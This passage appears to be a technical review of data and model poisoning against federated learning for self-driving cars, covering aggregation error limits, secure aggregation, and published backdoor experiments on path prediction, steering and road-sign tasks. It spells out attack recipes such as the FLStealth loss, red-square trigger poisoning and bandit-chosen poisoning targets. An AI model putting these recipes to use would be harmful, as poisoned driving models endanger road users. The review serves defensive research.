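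Aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning can fail on unusual data even when there is no attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes training a digit recognizer on 20 honest clients with different data, where some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%. The paper reports that the less accurate rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

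"Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing" introduces an attack called mimic, which works when clients' data differ. Every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, so the server can't tell the copies from an honest update. The copies make that client's data seem more typical than they are, and the server's aggregation rule then ignores more of the other clients' updates.

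### The error that no rule can remove

Suppose an ice parameter of 0 best fits each dry-road car's recordings, and 1 best fits each snow car's. Each car's loss is half the squared difference between the parameter and that car's best-fitting value. The server is given an upper limit of three malicious cars out of nine, but not their identities.

The three cars that favour 1 might be the attackers. The honest cars would then all favour 0, and 0 would be the right answer. Alternatively, three of the cars that favour 0 might be attackers posing as dry-road cars. The six honest cars would then be evenly split, and the best value for them would be 0.5. The server receives the same nine updates in both cases, so it can't do better than choose 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 either way.

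Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error of this kind is unavoidable, however long training lasts. The lowest possible error is proportional to the share of malicious clients multiplied by the variance between honest clients' gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, derived a more precise limit:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\beta\, G^2}{4\,\big(1-(2+B^2)\,\beta\big)}$$

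Here ε is the error a method can guarantee not to exceed, measured as the squared slope of the honest clients' average loss. β is the share of malicious clients. *G* describes how much honest gradients differ even at the best shared model, and *B* describes how much more they may differ when the model is far from it. In the example, β is 1/3, *B* is 0 and *G*² is 0.25, so the limit is 0.0625, or 0.25 squared.

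The formula holds only while the malicious share is below 1/(2 + *B*²), and no method can guarantee anything at or above that share. The threshold is one half when *B* is 0 and one quarter when *B*² is 2. Allouah and colleagues tested extreme differences by giving each client images of a single digit. Four robust rules all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

The limit is small for a large fleet: with 100 compromised cars in a million and *B* = 0, it is about 0.000025 × *G*². With 4 compromised cars in a trial of 40, it rises to about 0.03 × *G*². If one of NVIDIA's two training systems were malicious, half the participants would be compromised, and no guarantee would be possible without other evidence.

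However, all these figures concern average loss. If 1% of the fleet drives on ice, a model can fail on ice and still have a low average loss. Excluding those cars also removes updates that might correct a backdoor active only in snow.

Defending against attackers can make the combined update less accurate even when every client is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites a proof that a rule able to withstand *b* attackers among *n* clients can miss the plain average of honest updates by a squared error of at least *b*/(*n* − *b*) times their variance. If six cars send 0 and three send 1, the variance is 2/9, so a rule built for three attackers can have a squared error of 1/9. The median has that error because it returns 0 instead of the average, 1/3. An operator who overestimates the number of attackers therefore makes the model worse for drivers with unusual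 data.

New rules can't remove the limit. For example, the 2026 paper *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* proposes a rule whose error is within a constant factor of the limit, the best any rule can do in the worst case.

The limit no longer applies if the network is large enough to fit every honest car's data at once, because *G* is then 0 at the best model and the unavoidable error disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best solution if there are few enough attackers. Trusted recordings of icy roads would also help, because the server could check whether the unusual updates improve the model on ice. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) takes another approach, in which each client keeps its own final part of the model and shares only the rest. In its theoretical analysis,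 honest clients come to agree on the shared part as they train longer or on more data. A carmaker's cars would then no longer all drive with the same model, which would make testing before release harder.

### Bucketing and neighbour mixing

In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups and averages each group. It then applies a robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from each other than the original updates do.

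If the server divides the six 0s and three 1s at random into three groups of three, the median of the group averages is 0 only when all three snow cars land in the same group. In the other 81 of the 84 possible arrangements, the median is 1/3, so the snow cars affect the result in about 96% of rounds.

Bucketing can also help attackers, because one malicious update contaminates its whole group. If the three unusual cars were attackers sending 100, the median would be about 33 in 96% of rounds, compared with a median of 0 without bucketing. With groups of size *s*, the share of contaminated groups can be up to *s* times the share of malicious updates, so the groups have to be small.

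Karimireddy and colleagues used groups of two. These are their accuracies on digits when clients have different data:

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
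| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

(In the mimic tests, 5 of the 25 clients were malicious.)

Bucketing helped every robust rule that had a problem, though Krum still performed poorly under attack. Centred clipping hardly needed bucketing. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use, but the operator has to choose its clipping distance.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduces nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Here *n* is the number of updates and *f* is the expected number of attackers. If *f* is 1, each of the nine cars' updates becomes an average of eight. The dry-road values become 0.25, the snow values become 0.375, and the median is 0.25. If *f* is 3, the dry-road updates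 are averaged only with one another and the median is 0 again. Mixing therefore helps the snow cars only when *f* is less than the number of snow cars.

Allouah and colleagues tested 17 clients with very different data, 4 of them malicious, on handwritten digits. These are the accuracies under whichever of five attacks did the most damage:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
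|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing was clearly better in the worst case, although bucketing with the geometric median did better against three of the five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%, and even the best combination scored 19 points lower. The table reports the highest accuracy reached during training, which makes every method look better.

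In large rounds, mixing takes about as much computation as Krum because it has to find the neighbours. None of these tests used backdoors, so higher accuracy isn't evidence that either method blocks them.

### Momentum and regional groups

Honest updates differ partly because each client trains on a random selection of its own examples. Momentum averages out this randomness over several rounds, but it can't remove differences between the clients' data, so updates from a car that drives in snow will still reflect snowy conditions after averaging.

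Ruan and colleagues confirmed this in theory and in experiments without attackers. When clients had similar data but trained on one example at a time, robust rules nearly matched plain averaging if they used momentum and did much worse if they didn't. When clients had very different data and trained on 64 examples at a time, momentum made almost no difference, and robust rules still did worse than plain averaging.

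In a large fleet, each car takes part too rarely for momentum to help, but it can train on more recordings before sending its update. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) finds that, in regression, one source of disagreement between honest clients shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round.

Regional grouping accounts for the differences in data by applying the server's rule separately to the dry-road and snow cars. The server then averages the two results, weighting each by the number of cars in its group. In the example, the medians are 0 and 1, and the combined result is 1/3. The company could also keep separate regional models, since Chellapandi and colleagues note that a single global model may not suit individual vehicles.

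Small regions are easier to attack, however. If 100 cars are compromised, they make up 0.01% of a fleet of one million but 0.5% of a region with 20,000 cars. If the server accepts the location a car reports, an attacker can report that all of their cars are in the smallest region. Grouping cars by camera type may also work better than grouping them by region if camera type affects the updates more.

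### How secure aggregation hides the updates

Encryption between a car and the server stops others from reading the update on the way. This matters because compromised clients on a wireless network might overhear honest updates and use them to disguise their own, as Wan and colleagues point out. The server still decrypts each update, and the update can reveal some of the car's data. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates as well.

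One common design uses masks that cancel out:

1. Each pair of cars in the round agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. The server passes their messages along but can't work out the numbers.
2. One car in the pair adds the secret number to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. Each car sends its masked update to the server.
4. The server adds up all the masked updates. Every secret number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum equals the sum of the real updates.

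Suppose cars A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 10, and C is malicious. Each pair shares a number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B share 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 8. A sends 1.0 + 5 − 3 = 3.0, B sends 1.2 − 5 + 8 = 4.2, and C sends 10 + 3 − 8 = 5.0. The total is 12.2, the same as for the original updates, but C's number no longer stands out. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, so the server can learn nothing from a masked value by itself.

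If a car loses its connection after step 2, its masks don't cancel. The cars therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough cars stay connected, they can use these pieces to help the server remove the leftover masks.

The server can still average updates it cannot read, but a median requires the individual values, Krum requires the distances between updates, and FLTrust requires the angle of each one. Clipping fails too, because the server can't measure any update's length. It could ask the cars to clip their own updates, but a compromised car would ignore the request. The server also can't tell afterwards which car sent a malicious update.

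### Defences that work on hidden updates

A car can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, a scrambled version that it can't later change. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the committed update is within the limit and is the same one that the car masked. The server leaves out any car without a valid proof. If all cars have equal weight, this limits the size of an attacker's update as much as norm clipping does, but it doesn't restrict the update's direction. The car must compute the proof, which takes more work for a larger model. A 200-megabyte driving model has about 50 million parameters at four bytes each, so an operator should measure the proving time on the car's own computer before relying on this defence.

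Several servers can instead run a robust rule together without any one of them seeing an update. Each car splits its update into random pieces that add up to the original and sends one piece to each server. The servers then use multiparty computation, a set of methods for calculating a result from the pieces. Adding updates is easy because each server can add its own pieces, but multiplying and comparing hidden numbers requires many messages between servers. The servers need independent operators because enough servers working together could reconstruct the updates.

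Mia and Amini measured this cost on traffic-light images with 20 clients. They ran the experiment on one laptop-class computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. These are their results for 50 rounds with the fastest of four protocols:

| | FedAvg | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 4.05 hours | 13.99 hours |
| Communications | 216,266 | 3,019,221 |

FLTrust took about 17 minutes per round. If time grew in proportion to the number of cars, a round with 1,000 cars would take about 14 hours on the same computer. Proper servers would be much faster, but a driving network would probably be larger, and a rule that compares every pair of cars would scale worse. Mia and Amini also use the term "secure aggregation" for robust rules such as FLAME, which don't by themselves hide anything from the server, so a reader should check which meaning a privacy claim relies on.

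The third option is to run secure aggregation within small groups. The server receives one total per group and applies a robust rule to the totals, much as in bucketing. With groups of ten, a round of 1,000 cars produces 100 totals, and the cars need 4,500 shared secrets instead of 499,500.

Splitting the cars into groups of ten hides each car's update among ten instead of 1,000, which weakens privacy. A moderately unusual malicious update is also harder to detect than it would be alone, because it counts for only a tenth of its group's average, while the random variation between honest averages falls only to about a third. If a flaw gives an attacker control of 5% of the fleet, about 40% of groups of ten contain a compromised car. With groups of 20, the figure is about 64%, so a median of the group totals no longer has an honest majority to rely on. Cars should be assigned to groups at random,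 outside the server's control, because a dishonest server could put one real car in a group with nine fake ones and work out its update.

For a national fleet with secure aggregation, size proofs and small groups are the more practical choices, and they can be combined. A robust aggregation rule run by several servers is better suited to a few data centres, which have reliable connections and few updates to compare. If the carmaker's server is allowed to read individual updates, ordinary clipping adds far less overhead than any of these methods and doesn't discard updates from cars driving in snow.

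## What the experiments on driving tasks found

In simulated federations of 8 to 40 clients, attackers who controlled at least a tenth of the clients planted backdoors in networks that steer, predict a car's path or read road signs. The danger those backdoors would pose on a road is less clear. The study closest to a carmaker's real task found only a small average change in the predicted path. The attackers in these experiments also controlled a far larger share of the clients than they could expect to in a national fleet.

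### Predicting the car's path

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that takes one camera image and predicts the car's path as 17 points in three dimensions. The images come from Zenseact's public dataset, which covers 14 European countries. The labels come from the recording car's positioning and motion sensors.

The federation had 40 clients, 4 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 at random in each round, as in the earlier example of a 40-car trial. On average, one update in ten was malicious. Training lasted 30 rounds, and every client received 60 new images per round because a real car might have to delete old recordings to make room. Only the selected clients trained, so they used 18,000 images, a quarter of the 72,000 available.

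The loss measures how far the predicted points are from the real ones. Garg and colleagues report the test loss averaged over the last ten rounds, which was 3.11 with no attack and no defence.

### An attack that ruins the predictions

FLStealth is an untargeted attack. The malicious client first trains an honest model, θ_H. It then trains a second model, θ_B, to make large errors while staying close to the honest one:

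$$L = -\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B)$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two models' parameters. The minus sign rewards errors. The researchers set κ to 10⁻⁹, but the reward still matters because the differences between parameters are tiny too. If a typical parameter differs by 0.0001, the MSE is 10⁻⁸, the same size as the reward for a prediction loss of 10.

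They compared FLStealth with three simpler attacks. Label flipping multiplies the true path by −100, gradient ascent raises the loss without hiding, and shuffling rearranges rows of parameters. These are the average losses over ten runs, where lower is better:

| Defence | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Shuffling | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 342 billion |
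| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.2 billion |
| Loss-based rejection (LFR) | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

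The scores reach billions because the error in a predicted path, unlike a classifier's error rate, has no upper limit. A few bad runs can also dominate the average. LFR's average of 42.5 could come from nine normal runs and one with a loss of about 397, and Garg and colleagues say that the attack rarely bypassed LFR completely.

When it did, at least two attackers were in the round. Suppose one pushes a parameter up by 10 and the other pushes it down by 10. Together they do little harm, but removing either one makes the model worse, so LFR keeps both and discards honest updates. The trimmed mean dropped only two values from each end, which left it vulnerable in rounds with more than two attackers. About 4% of rounds would contain three or four, and about 72% of 30-round runs would include at least one such round.

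Loss Defence tests each client's model separately on the server's own data. It caught FLStealth, which raises the loss, but gave no protection against shuffling. LossFusion runs both LFR and Loss Defence and keeps whichever combined model has the lower loss on the server's data. It withstood all four attacks, but the researchers used the same κ against every defence. A lower κ would hide the attack better but weaken it, so a fair test of LossFusion would tune κ against it specifically.

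### The Off-Track Attack

The second attack is a backdoor. The malicious client adds a red square to 18 of its 60 images (30%) and changes the last five points of the recorded path so that the car turns right. It then trains normally, so the attack requires only control over the client's data. A car that uploads recordings could send the same altered images and positions.

The researchers chose the settings by trial and error. The square's colour made no difference, but the attack weakened when the square's height fell to about 5% of the image's, so they used 10%. A square in the centre worked best, but the researchers placed it at random because an attacker would struggle to centre it on a real road. They couldn't teach the car to go straight or zigzag. Poisoning too few images didn't teach the model the trigger, and poisoning too many made the client easy to identify.

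These are the average losses over five runs:

| Defence | Clean images | Images with the square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |

(The paper prints 0.33 as LFR's difference, but its two scores differ by 0.39.)

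Without a defense, the loss rose by only about 10% when the square appeared. Some of that rise may come from the square hiding part of the scene rather than from the backdoor. The table has no score for an unpoisoned model on the same images, which would separate the two effects.

The average also doesn't show which points have the errors. The attacker changed only 5 of the 17 points, so if those five points account for the whole rise of 0.33, each would be off by a further 1.1. If the loss is in metres, that is about one metre at points that appear to be 95 to 155 metres ahead. Either the trigger produced a real turn in only some of the images, or it usually bent the path very slightly. An attack success rate, such as the share of images in which the path left its lane, would show which of these happened.

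Garg and colleagues found that Multi-Krum's predictions still followed the attacker's path when the trigger was present, even though the difference in average loss was only 0.06. A small difference in average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. They also call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective against the attack in one place but conclude elsewhere that no defence countered it.

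They also say that one successful malicious update leaves the trigger in place for every client from then on. Research on how honest training erodes backdoors makes that doubtful, and this experiment can't confirm it because the attackers could take part until the last round.

The researchers divided the images among clients at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Data would differ more between real cars, which would probably make similarity-based rules less reliable.

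Their physical test used one scene. They photographed a person beside a road in Singapore holding up a computer screen with the trigger, then edited the person out to make a comparison image. The model, trained with LossFusion, predicted a sensible path for the edited image and a turn to the right for the original. This suggests that a camera can pick up the trigger, but the edit removed the person as well as the trigger. A third photograph, of the same person holding a blank screen, would have shown whether the person or the trigger caused the turn.

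### Steering

Steering networks output an angle, which makes a narrow attack difficult. A network that learns the wrong angle for sharp bends may also steer differently on gentle ones, where a tester would notice. To address this, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit-based data poisoning attack against federated learning for autonomous driving models*, use an attack that doesn't require seeing inside the model and chooses which range of steering angles to poison in each round based on how earlier attempts went.

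The choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler must decide between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might pay better. A standard solution gives each option *a* the score

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is its average reward, $n_a$ is how often the attacker has tried it and *t* is the number of rounds so far. Suppose that after 20 rounds, the attacker has poisoned gentle bends 16 times with an average reward of 0.6 and sharp bends 4 times with an average of 0.3. The scores are 1.21 and 1.52, so the attacker tries sharp bends again, because four attempts are too few to rule them out.

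Wang, Li and colleagues adapt this type of rule and report that their version outperforms the poisoning attacks they compared it with. The method depends on repeated attempts, so it suits a small federation best.

*SecFedDrive* (Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested a backdoor on steering with ten clients. The data were real road images from a public Udacity dataset, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and images from the driving simulator CARLA. The trigger was a small green patch. With no defence, the backdoor's success rate was 93.58% with one attacker, 98.25% with three and 99.73% with five. The loss on clean data stayed about the same.

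The defence has two parts. Before training, the first part compares each image with the previous one and removes it if the two differ suspiciously. The second, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the network give wrong outputs, then retrains the network to ignore it. The attack's success rate was 32% to 34% with the first part alone, about 5% with the second alone, and about 2% with both.

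These results are less reassuring than they look. The image check runs on the client, so an attacker who controls the car can switch it off. The defended network also differs from the undefended one, as its much shorter training time suggests, and the comparison doesn't include that network with both defences off. The attack's success rate is hard to interpret because the paper describes the attack in terms of a target class and doesn't specify how large a steering error counts as a success.

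The published formula for spotting a backdoored client also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the average pattern size from the client's pattern size and flags high scores, but a backdoored client should have an unusually small pattern. If nine clients have patterns of size 10 and the backdoored one has size 2, the backdoored client's score is negative, so it isn't flagged. The code may handle this correctly, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to flag low scores instead.

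### Crashes in simulated traffic

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested closed-loop driving, in which each action changes what happens next. In the experiments above, the network's output did not control a car. The researchers built a highway simulator from drone recordings of a road in Baltimore and trained a network to control a car's acceleration and braking between other vehicles.

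The network learns by trial and error, with a reward for avoiding collisions and a large penalty for causing one. Its input is eight numbers: the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, and the speeds and accelerations of those two vehicles and the car itself. It has no camera. Two of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round.

With no attack, the network avoided a collision in every test scenario under all 12 aggregation rules. Under plain averaging, the eight main untargeted attacks cut the share of scenarios without a collision to between 8% and 15%. In one example, the vehicle in front braked hard and the poisoned controller kept accelerating into it.

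The table gives the success rates of three backdoor attacks. The last column gives the share of scenarios without a collision under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, so higher is better there.

| Rule | BACKDOORL | BadRL | MARNet | No collision, *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.5% | 81.7% | 90.1% | 11.5% |
| Median | 5.6% | 9.9% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 56.2% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 23.2% |
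| Krum | 77.8% | 3.1% | 63.0% | 27.3% |
| FLTrust | 9.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 100% |
| FLAME | 6.9% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 29.2% |
| SecApp | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 100% |

SecApp, the researchers' own rule, finds updates that lie close to a majority of the others, picks the most central one, and uses it to limit how far any update may be from the previous round's result. It withstood every attack in the main tests, including an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of the rule. But its thresholds need careful tuning. Raising one from 10 to 100 cut the no-collision rate under the adaptive attack from 100% to 34.7%, and an operator would have to choose the value without knowing which attack to expect.

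Under plain averaging, the backdoored models had no-collision rates of 14% to 27%. If those rates describe driving without the trigger, the backdoors were not very stealthy, because a short test would expose them. If they describe driving with the trigger, the table doesn't show how well the poisoned models drive normally.

### Signs, traffic lights and object detection

The sign experiment in *Beyond Corner Patches*, which places a blue cap above a stop sign, remains the most useful one here for judging backdoors. In *Exploring the Limitations of Federated Learning*, Almutairi and Barnawi (2025) also attack federated sign classification, using a method based on the Wasserstein metric, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another.

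Mia and Amini tested 14 aggregation rules against seven poisoning attacks on a traffic-light task, with 5 of 20 clients malicious. Plain averaging stayed at least 97.97% accurate against six of the attacks, but the seventh, a backdoor with enlarged updates, cut its accuracy to 51.30%. Several other failed combinations of rule and attack scored exactly 51.20%, which suggests that those models gave the same answer for nearly every image.

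FLTrust and FLAME kept accuracy above 98% under all seven attacks. The comparison reports overall accuracy but no attack success rate, so it doesn't show whether they blocked the backdoor.

Object detection, in which a network draws a box around each car and pedestrian in an image, is a gap in this research. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor in object detectors that disrupts estimates of the distance to other cars, but it doesn't involve federated learning. In simple camera geometry, an object's distance is inversely proportional to its height in the image. If a detector draws a box at 80% of the correct height, a car 40 metres away appears to be 50 metres away, and the driver-assistance system may brake late. The same data poisoning could in principle enter through a federated client, but none of the federated studies discussed here tested this.

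### Studies that don't involve seeing the road

Some vehicle studies concern network security instead of driving. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that decides whether messages from other vehicles are part of a flooding attack. The study simulates 100 vehicles, 94 of which have data. There is no server, so each vehicle averages its model with those of the vehicles in contact with it.

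A particular position in the message triggers the backdoor, which makes the model accept a malicious message as harmless. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10% of its data gave the attack a 94% success rate. In the network, attacking 10 vehicles gave an average success rate of just over 20%, and reaching 90% required attacking 70.

Demir and colleagues conclude that training together makes vehicles more resilient, but the average doesn't show how far the backdoor spread. Ten fully compromised vehicles would contribute nearly 11 percentage points to the average even if no other vehicle learned the trigger. Separate figures for attacked and honest vehicles would be more informative.

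Lam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Autonomous Vehicles against Poisoning Attacks*, used data from real vehicles to train models to detect attacks on a car's internal network. They found the models highly robust as long as most clients were honest. This result is useful for intrusion detection but is little evidence of how robust a camera network would be. Liu and Papadimitratos's road-condition research does use camera images, and is mainly of interest for how it excludes clients and repairs the model.

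### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Task | Clients (malicious) | Clients per round | Defences | Backdoor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Path from a camera image | 40 (4) | 10, at random | Six | Loss rose by 0.06 to 0.39 with the trigger |
| Kumar and colleagues | Steering angle | 10 (1, 3 or 5) | All | Image check and Neural Cleanse | 94–99.7% undefended, about 2% defended |
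| Zhang, Fang and colleagues | Braking in simulated traffic | 10 (2) | All | 11 rules besides plain averaging | 82–90% undefended, 3–78% defended |
| *Beyond Corner Patches* | Road signs | 8 (2) | All | Four rules | 100% undefended, 90–99% defended |
| Mia and Amini | Traffic lights | 20 (5) | Apparently all | 13 rules besides plain averaging | Accuracy only |
| Demir and colleagues | Flooding messages | 100 (10 to 70) | Vehicles in contact | None in this result | 20% to 90% |

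The smallest attacker share in the table is 10%, a thousand times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning. With equal weights, the four attackers in the path-prediction study had as much total influence as if they had supplied every update in three rounds. An attacker would need about 6,000 cars in a fleet of a million to have the same influence over 500 rounds. The results therefore apply more directly to a pilot with a few dozen cars than to a large fleet.

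Random selection accounts for much of that difference. Almutairi and Barnawi (2024), in *A comprehensive analysis of model poisoning attacks in federated learning*, compared cross-device and cross-silo training on three datasets and found that how the server selects clients can be a simple but robust defence in the cross-device setting. They tested untargeted attacks, so the finding may not hold for backdoors.

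None of the experiments in the table used a real fleet or trained on a vehicle's own computer. Real cars lose their connection, switch off during training and run different software versions, all of which affect how many malicious and honest updates reach the server.

None of the experiments let a poisoned camera network drive a car. The steering study used CARLA only as a source of still images, although the simulator can also run a car in a closed loop. A test could place the trigger beside a simulated road and count how often the car leaves its lane with a poisoned and an unpoisoned model. This would show whether a small change in the predicted path leads to a crash or the car corrects it a moment later.

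## Testing the model before release, excluding vehicles and repairing damage

A poisoned model does no harm on the road until cars use it to drive, so the carmaker can test it for as long as it likes before release. Tests detect damage to ordinary driving much more reliably than they detect a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If they reveal a problem, the carmaker still has to find the cars that caused it, exclude them from training and undo their effect on the model.

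### Checks before release

The basic check is to run the model on labelled scenes that no client trained on. Reporting results separately for each class of sign or road surface exposes targeted label flipping, because the test includes the attacked class. The check misses a backdoor if the test scenes don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in one scene out of 100,000, a test of 50,000 scenes has about a 39% chance of including it. When the test does include it and the model is 95% accurate, the backdoor adds one error to about 2,500 others.

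Testers can run a trigger search such as Neural Cleanse, from the steering study, without knowing the trigger. For each output, the search looks for a pattern that produces that output when added to almost any image, and an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. This works better for stickers and patches than for rare sign designs or changes to a whole scene. It can also miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs, unless the tester searches every pair of original and target classes. For the 43 classes in the German traffic-sign benchmark, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. The search may also find only one piece of a split trigger, and label flipping leaves no trigger to find.

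The company can also run the new and previous versions of the model on the same recordings and review the images on which they disagree. The recordings don't need labels, so the company can use far more footage. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of a million images, people review 5,000. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the previous version, or one whose trigger isn't in the footage.

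In a limited release, a small part of the fleet gets the new model first. If the trigger is a particular billboard that 5,000 of a million cars pass each month, about five cars in a 1,000-car release would pass it in a month, and someone would have to notice what went wrong. An attacker who places the trigger by hand can wait until the full release to do so.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes that each car test a new model on the car's own validation data and return to the previous version if the results look abnormal. Medam designed this check for models that detect false messages from other vehicles and reports no experiments. For a camera model, the check could reveal failures in conditions that the company's test set lacks, such as a particular kind of snow, but it would miss a trigger that the car has never recorded.

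### Relabelling dangerous roads as safe ones

The most complete work on excluding vehicles and repairing the model comes from two researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They study neural networks that classify the road surface ahead from a camera image, so a car can slow down before reaching ice or standing water.

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, simulated targeted label flipping, in which malicious vehicles relabel hazardous surfaces as safe ones. Depending on the task, they label water as dry road, gravel as asphalt, or a severely uneven road as smooth. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that labels come from drivers' feedback or annotation tools, which a compromised car could falsify.

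There were 40 clients, 12 of them malicious, and the server picked 8 at random in each of 60 rounds. The main measure was recall of the attacked class (the share of its test images that the model classifies correctly). Averaged over three networks and three tasks, recall was 77% without an attack and 54% under attack with plain averaging. The researchers' defence, FLARE (unrelated to NVIDIA's software of the same name), raised it to 60%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss.

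The study's attack success rates are less useful because, in several rows, the success rate and the recall add up to more than 100%, even though the model can't classify a photograph both correctly and as the attacker's class.

The study also proposes an accuracy score that penalizes dangerous mistakes more heavily. It arranges the surfaces from least to most hazardous and gives each prediction the weight

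$$d_{i,j} = \left(\frac{e}{2}\right)^{|i-j|}$$

where *i* is the position of the true surface in that order, *j* is the position of the predicted one and *e* is about 2.718. Mistaking a wet road for a dry one gets a weight of 1.36, while mistaking ice for a dry road gets 4.64. A release test could use a score like this, but the formula depends only on the distance between classes. It penalizes a car for mistaking dry road for ice as much as for mistaking ice for dry road, although only the second mistake makes the car underestimate the danger.

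A release test with enough labelled photographs of water would have detected this attack, but it would not have identified the 12 malicious clients. FLARE and its successors try to identify such clients.

### How FedTrident works

FedTrident extends the filtering in FLARE with a repair step and a rating that rises and falls with each car's behaviour. It builds on DEFEND, an intermediate version with a simpler rating and no repair step.

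The method relies on the classifier's last layer, which has one output neuron per class and predicts the class whose neuron scores highest. When an attacker labels images of water as dry, training lowers the "water" score on those images and raises the "dry" score. Training on honest cars does the opposite, so the parameters feeding those two neurons should differ most clearly between attackers and honest cars.

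In each round, the server calculates how much each car changed the parameters of each output neuron. Liu and Papadimitratos give neuron *l* the score

$$S_l = \Big(\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l} \rVert\Big)\,(1 + I_l)$$

Here $\Delta_{k,l}$ is car *k*'s change to that neuron's parameters. $I_l$ is one minus the average cosine between each car's change and the mean change, so it is zero when all the changes point in the same direction. Suppose the changes to the "ice" neuron have a total size of 14 and $I_l$ is 0.1, while those to the "dry" neuron have a total size of 12 and $I_l$ is 0.5. The scores are 15.4 and 18, so "dry" ranks first because its changes differ more in direction. The server treats the two highest-scoring neurons as the ones under attack.

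It then compares the cars' updates using only the parameters of those two neurons. A statistical method called a Gaussian mixture model divides the updates into two groups. The server discards the denser group, on the assumption that cars with the same malicious aim send similar updates, and averages the rest with equal weights.

An optional test checks the new shared model on labelled images. If recall of the suspected class falls too far, or too many of its images move to the suspected target class, the server keeps the previous round's model. The threshold is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Because the server compares each round only with the one before it, recall could fall by 5 points in each of four rounds without triggering a rejection. Comparing the model with the last released version would catch the cumulative drop. The printed algorithm also rejects a round if recall improves by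 less than the threshold, so the sign needs to be corrected in any implementation.

Each car starts with a rating of 0.80 out of 1. An accepted update adds 0.05. A rejected update subtracts 0.15 times the number of rejections in a row, so three consecutive rejections lower the rating by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 and bring a new car's rating to zero. The server then excludes the car and subtracts its earlier contributions from the shared model.

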